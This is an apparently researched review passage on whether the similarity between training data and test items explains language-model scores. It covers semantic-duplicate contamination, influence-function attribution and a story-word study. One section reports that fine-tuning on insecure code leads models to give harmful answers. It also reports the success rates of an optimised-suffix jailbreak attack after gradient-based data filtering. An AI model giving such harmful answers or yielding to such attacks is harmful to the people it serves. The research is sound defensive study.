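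This agrees with the 2023 result for single questions, but it is weak evidence about language models. Pretraining on unlabelled molecules helped little, and for some tasks pretraining on English Wikipedia articles gave much of the same benefit. A much simpler method using standard chemical features did better on almost all the datasets. If pretraining teaches a model little about a task, the model's performance should depend little on how similar the task is to the pretraining data.

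### Whether the embeddings are to blame

The weak results for single questions could also mean that the embeddings miss the kind of similarity that matters. Developers usually train embedding models to find related passages or sentences with the same meaning, but a language model may learn from other features of a text. In *Analyzing Similarity Metrics for Data Selection for Language Model Pretraining*, Sam, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2025) tested this by grouping texts from the Pile by embedding and checking whether texts in the same group were about equally hard for a language model to predict. Embeddings from a small language model they had trained on the Pile did much better on this test than ready-made ones, including those from a newer model built for retrieval.

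They also used each set of embeddings to remove redundant text before pretraining a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Average performance over 23 tasks was 51.9 with randomly selected text, between 52.9 and 53.3 with the ready-made embeddings, and 53.8 with the best embeddings from the small language model. So ready-made embeddings are useful for selecting pretraining data, though not the best option.

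The choice of embedding probably explains little of the 2023 result. Sam and colleagues did not test Sentence-T5, the model that Yauney and colleagues used, and they studied how to make training data more varied, not how to predict scores. In the fine-tuning experiments for *LMD3*, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found no significant difference between ready-made embeddings and ones taken from the language model itself. Most of the embedding models that Mizrahi and colleagues tried for BETR also gave similar results. A better embedding might strengthen a weak correlation, but the benchmarks would still differ in difficulty.

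### Similar text and semantic duplicates

Embeddings may have a more basic limitation, because two texts can be about the same thing without posing the same problem. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied training on semantic duplicates, which they call soft contamination. A semantic duplicate is worded differently from a test item but poses the same problem or supplies its solution. Standard filters mainly match shared strings of words, and none of the filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates they had found.

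To measure the effect, they fine-tuned Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on three benchmarks: MuSR (murder mysteries with two suspects), ZebraLogic (logic puzzles), and MBPP (short programming tasks). They split each benchmark in half, trained on copies or semantic duplicates of one half (the "seen" items), and tested the model on both halves. A semantic duplicate of a MuSR item, for example, might tell a new story with the same underlying clues. For comparison, they also trained on the non-duplicate items in Olmo's training data whose embeddings were closest to the benchmark's. The table gives accuracy (%), with ranges where they tried several versions.

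| Fine-tuning data | Tested on | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All items | 66.0 | 36.9 | 46.4 |
| Exact copies | Seen half | 87.9 | 48.4 | 63.0 |
| Exact copies | Unseen half | 87.3 | 43.4 | 48.8 |
| Semantic duplicates | Seen half | 85.7–87.5 | 28.0–39.2 | 55.1 |
| Semantic duplicates | Unseen half | 86.0–87.9 | 28.4–36.8 | 53.6 |
| Nearest non-duplicates | All items | 65.3–68.6 | 22.9 | 48.8 |

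On MuSR, semantic duplicates raised accuracy by about 20 points, as much as exact copies did, while the nearest non-duplicates left it almost unchanged. The results on the other benchmarks are less clear. Semantic duplicates barely helped on ZebraLogic, and one version lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. On MBPP, the 7-point gain on unseen tasks could be due to chance, because each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points.

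Olmo's training data already contained exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic and semantic duplicates of every MBPP task, so the "unseen" items were not really new to the model.

Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that the gains come from duplication and not from a similar topic. For MuSR, their comparison does not quite show this. The highest cosine similarity between a MuSR problem and anything in Olmo's training data was only about 0.4, and they found no problems of the same kind in the data they searched, so even the nearest texts were not very similar. The duplicates also came with worked solutions by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, which may account for some of the gain.

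Accuracy rose just as much on the unseen half of MuSR. Those mysteries had no duplicates in the fine-tuning data, only other mysteries built in the same way. A supporter of the similarity hypothesis could fairly count this as evidence that similarity helps, if "similar" means similar in structure rather than subject.

They then tried a more realistic dose, with four duplicates of each seen mystery among 10,000 training examples. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on unseen mysteries was 10 to 11 points higher than without duplicates in all three models. For Olmo, part of that gap came from the model trained without duplicates getting worse between the fifth and tenth passes. The dose is less realistic than it sounds, because they duplicated all 125 seen mysteries at once, which made duplicates 5% of the training examples. All of these experiments used fine-tuning, and the effect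 in pretraining may differ.

With BETR, Mizrahi and colleagues raised scores by selecting text whose embeddings were close to those of benchmark examples, but Spiesberger and colleagues found that the closest non-duplicates did not help. Scale may explain the conflict, since the effect of a modest preference for relevant text could add up over a trillion tokens of pretraining but be too small to see in a short fine-tuning run. BETR may also work partly by collecting semantic duplicates. Removing documents with word-for-word overlap made almost no difference to its scores, but such a filter would leave most semantic duplicates in place. Repeating the BETR experiment without semantic duplicates would help settle the matter.

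## What does the result mean for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data?

Yauney and colleagues called similarity a common but misleading "post-hoc justification" for a model's performance. They recommended training data attribution instead, which uses methods that estimate which training examples caused a given output. They did not test these methods and left the comparison with similarity to future work. Later experiments mostly support the recommendation. Attribution methods that use a model's gradients are usually better than similarity at finding examples that change the model's output, though plain word matching is often better at finding a text that states the answer.

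Attribution also has a narrower scope than the similarity hypothesis. It can estimate which texts made a model more likely to answer that Dante was born in Florence, but it can't explain why the model does better on trivia than on logic puzzles, because the puzzles may simply be harder.

### From a missing example to a formula

Attribution starts from the question of how a model's output would change if a particular example had been missing from the training data. The direct way to answer it is to train the model with and without the example, several times each because training is partly random, and compare the results. This is feasible for a tiny model, but not for a large one, and certainly not for every document in C4.

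Influence functions replace the retraining with an estimate. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, give the standard formula:

$$\mathcal{I}(x_{tr}, x_{te}) = g_{te}^{\top} H^{-1} g_{tr}.$$

Here $g_{tr}$ is the gradient for the training example, a list of how much the model's prediction loss on that example would change with a small change in each parameter, and $g_{te}$ is the gradient for the test text. The Hessian, $H$, describes how sharply the training loss curves as the parameters move. If the model has $N$ training examples and has reached a minimum of its loss, removing one example shifts the parameters by about $H^{-1}g_{tr}/N$. Multiplying that shift by $g_{te}$ gives the predicted change in the loss on the test text. The score omits the factor $1/N$ because it is the same for every example. A positive score means the example helped, because removing it should raise the loss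 on the test text.

Suppose a model has two parameters, the test gradient is (1, 1), training example A has the gradient (2, 0), and example B has (0, 1). Without the Hessian, A scores 2 and B scores 1. Now suppose the loss has a curvature of 4 along the first parameter and 1 along the second. With the Hessian included, A's score falls to 2/4 = 0.5, while B's stays at 1. The rest of the training data constrains the first parameter more tightly, so removing A changes that parameter less.

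The full Hessian of a model with billions of parameters would have billions of rows and columns, so researchers either compress the gradients and estimate the Hessian from them, or leave the Hessian out and take the dot product of the two gradients. The dot product is also a measure of similarity, but it compares the changes that two texts would make to the model, not the texts themselves.

Even compressed gradients take up a lot of space. For 2.2 million examples and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, an earlier method, LoGRA, needed 1,639 GiB. LoRIF, developed by Li and colleagues, compresses each gradient further. It needed 81 GiB for slightly worse results than LoGRA's, or 647 GiB for much better ones.

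### Whether attribution does better than similarity

Li and colleagues compared these methods with RepSim, which ranks training examples by the cosine similarity of a model's internal representations. They had Olmo answer 1,000 prompts and used each method to retrieve the eight highest-ranked training examples for each answer. They then trained the model for one more step on those eight examples and measured how much the probability of its answer rose. A language model also rated the relevance of the top example from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (nearly identical).

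| Method | What it compares | Relevance of top example | Rise in answer's probability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepSim | Internal representations | 2.83 | 0.144 |
| LoGRA | Gradients | 2.49 | 0.546 |
| LoRIF (647 GiB) | Gradients | 3.04 | 0.986 |

RepSim's examples looked more relevant than LoGRA's but raised the probability only about a quarter as much. LoRIF did best on both measures, although the rating model scored nearly 18% of its top examples as completely irrelevant.

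This test favours gradient methods because they pick examples whose gradients align with the answer's, and the extra training step then moves the model along those same gradients. Li and colleagues suspect this is why RepSim does badly on the test.

For a fairer comparison, they retrained GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) on different subsets of the data. They drew 100 random halves of 232,585 training passages and trained five models on each half. They then checked whether the sum of a method's scores for the passages in each half predicted how well the resulting models did on a test passage. The average rank correlation was 0.01 for RepSim and 0.34 for the best version of LoRIF. EK-FAC, a slower influence method, reached 0.39 but took 20 hours to score 487 test passages, while LoRIF took about five minutes.

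Gradients without the Hessian reached only 0.06, so most of the benefit came from correcting for curvature. The test may be a little unfair to RepSim, since people normally use similarity to find a few close examples, not to add up scores for over 100,000 mostly unrelated ones.

Li and colleagues also tested the original counterfactual directly, using only 1,024 training passages. They removed 50 passages one at a time and repeated the experiment with 50 random seeds, for 2,550 training runs in total. The correlation between LoRIF's scores and the measured effects averaged 0.40. Measurement noise may explain some of the shortfall, but LoRIF's ranking was rough even on this small training set.

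Removing groups of passages produced clearer effects. Removing the 1% of training passages with the highest LoRIF scores raised perplexity by an average of 2.87 across 10 test passages, while removing the lowest-scoring 1% lowered it by 0.68. Both removals shortened training equally, so shorter training cannot explain the difference.

### Supporting texts and causes

Li and colleagues' tests on large models covered only fine-tuning data. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, had already tried attribution on pretraining data. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4 and searched all of C4 for the sources of 5,415 facts, such as which country Carleton College is in. The stored gradients took up 87 terabytes.

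They compared their gradient method, TrackStar, with a text embedding model called Gecko and with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight. For each fact, they noted the rank of the first retrieved passage that stated it. The mean reciprocal rank averages 1 divided by that rank, so a method that always put the first such passage second would score 0.5. They also trained the model for one step on each of the top ten passages separately and averaged the rise in the correct answer's probability.

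| Method | What it compares | Mean reciprocal rank | Rise in answer's probability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Words | 0.687 | 0.83 |
| Gecko | Text embeddings | 0.636 | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | Gradients | 0.338 | 2.11 |

BM25 was twice as good at finding a passage that stated the fact, but TrackStar's passages had over twice the effect on the model. The better method depends on the purpose. Someone checking an answer needs a text that supports it, but a developer who wants to change the answer needs to know what caused it, which may not be that text.

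For example, when prompted for the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered "Addis Ababa". TrackStar's top passage was about a professor in California with the same first name. The model may have guessed the city from the name, in which case other texts containing that name could well have influenced its answer. But some of TrackStar's results were noise. Its top passage for the city where Cadillac was founded was an advertisement for a comics podcast.

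One more training step is also an imperfect test of what originally caused the answer. If the model learned a fact from a passage early in training, repeating that passage at the end may have little effect. Chang and colleagues suggest this saturation as one reason their method, TrackStar, retrieved supporting passages less often for the most common facts. They also found that TrackStar's results matched factual support more closely as models grew and trained for longer.

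In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of unknown sources by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts. In one task, each fact was the fixed output of a made-up function, taught by between 1 and 50 differently worded documents. With one document per fact, a gradient method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. With 50, it recovered less than 10% of them. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. RepSim was weak throughout. BM25, which matches words, remained strong, but its task was fairly easy because the functions had distinctive names that appeared in both the questions and the documents.

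Part of the decline may not be a failure. If 50 documents state the same fact, removing any one of them should change almost nothing, so a low influence score would be correct. Removing all 50 would change a lot, but scores for single documents are not designed to measure that.

Yu and colleagues did find a real weakness in the usual calculation. If the model gives a token the probability $p$, the standard loss is $-\ln p$, and its gradient shrinks towards zero as the model becomes confident. They replaced it with the negative log-odds, $-\ln[p/(1-p)]$. The two gradients are related by

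$$\nabla L_{\text{standard}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}.$$

At $p = 0.99$, the standard gradient is a hundredth of the log-odds gradient, so the words that state a well-learned fact hardly count, while the less predictable words around them dominate. Using the log-odds and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document added 35 to 72 percentage points to the share of correct documents found. The log-odds loss also improved results for all three gradient methods tested in a retraining experiment with real facts.

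Attribution results depend heavily on the method used. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. Methods based on gradients, internal representations, text embeddings and word overlap agreed little, and how much they agreed depended on the task. Anyone who says that attribution traced an answer to a document should name the method, just as anyone citing the 2023 study's similarity results should name the measure.

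### Unsafe behaviour from harmless-looking data

Attribution may be most useful when the training text looks nothing like the behaviour it causes. For example, fine-tuning a model on insecure code can lead it to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested whether gradients reveal this connection. They compared 6,000 examples of insecure code with 6,000 closely matched secure ones, and scored each by how well its gradient aligned with those of the model's harmful answers. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model, but 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

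They then applied a similar method to Tulu 3, a set of 939,343 fine-tuning examples. They removed the 20% whose gradients aligned best with a collection of unsafe responses, and trained three small models on the rest. For comparison, they instead removed the 20% whose content a language model judged worst. The table gives the success rate (%) of an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to harmful requests.

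| Model | All data | Judge's 20% removed | Gradient-selected 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 47.3 | 37 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38 | 39 | 30 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48 | 46 | 41 |

Gradient filtering also did better than removing 20% at random. Because Reddy and colleagues retrained the models, this is good evidence that the selected data as a whole made the models easier to attack. It doesn't show which features were responsible. The removed examples more often contained failed program runs and arithmetic told as a story, but Reddy and colleagues call these patterns only suggestive. They also didn't test a filter based on text embeddings, so the experiment doesn't show that gradients work better than similarity for this purpose.

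### Other work from Mimno's group

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney, Reif, Mimno and colleagues used the more expensive method of changing the pretraining data and training new models. They criticised developers for relying on "empirically unsupported intuitions" about data, and trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each to test some of those intuitions.

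Developers often filter out training text that a classifier rates as low quality, meaning unlike sources such as books and Wikipedia. Longpre and colleagues found that removing the lowest-rated 9% of C4 improved question answering by 2.5% on average. Results improved most on academic and biomedical questions, by over 6%, and got 2.2% worse on questions about books. The classifier rates books highly and academic and biomedical text poorly, so one might have expected the opposite. They concluded that the characteristics of a text do not predict the effects of quality filtering, but they based this on comparing a few broad groups of questions and did not formally test prediction.

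They also removed one type of source at a time from the Pile. Without biomedical papers, performance on biomedical questions fell by 5.8%, as the similarity hypothesis would predict. But removing academic text raised performance on academic questions by 2.2%, while removing Common Crawl's web pages lowered it by 5.9%. They suggest that the web pages cover many academic topics. Common Crawl was also about twice as large as the academic portion. They trained only one model for each removal, so small differences may be noise.

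Performance also dropped by about 0.4 points on average for each year between the pretraining data and the test data, even after fine-tuning on text from the same period as the test data.

*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) examines a behaviour that seems out of proportion to the training data. Hamilton and Mimno asked four smaller models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI to write 20,000 stories, using simple prompts such as "Write a story". Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of eleven words, including "Elias", "keeper" and "clockmaker". Just over half contained "lighthouse".

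The Allen Institute publishes the training data of its model, OLMo 3, so Hamilton and Mimno could look there for the source of the words. They were rare in the pretraining data. Developers then use post-training data to turn a pretrained model into an assistant, and only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in that data (just under 4%) contained any of the words. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that models "do not simply mimic the dominant patterns" in their training data.

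They do not single out WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, as the cause. Data derived from WildChat contained 1,803 of the 3,053 stories, but it also supplied three quarters of all post-training stories. About 3% of its stories included any of the words, compared with 20% in a smaller dataset for teaching models to follow several instructions at once.

Dellinger (2026), in *Why Do Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Someone Named 'Elias Thorne'?*, reported that safety and alignment training might explain the pattern, though Hamilton and Mimno offer this only as speculation. Many of the other post-training stories contain adult content or copyrighted characters, and models may learn to prefer safer material.

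The study measures how often words occur but does not test what caused the model to use them. The overall rate of 4% may also be the wrong comparison, because many of the post-training stories are fan fiction, while the test prompts did not ask for a particular kind of story. The words could be much more common in post-training stories written for similarly open requests. Repeating OLMo 3's post-training without the 3,053 stories would be a direct test. If Elias and his lighthouse still appeared as often, those stories could not be the main cause.
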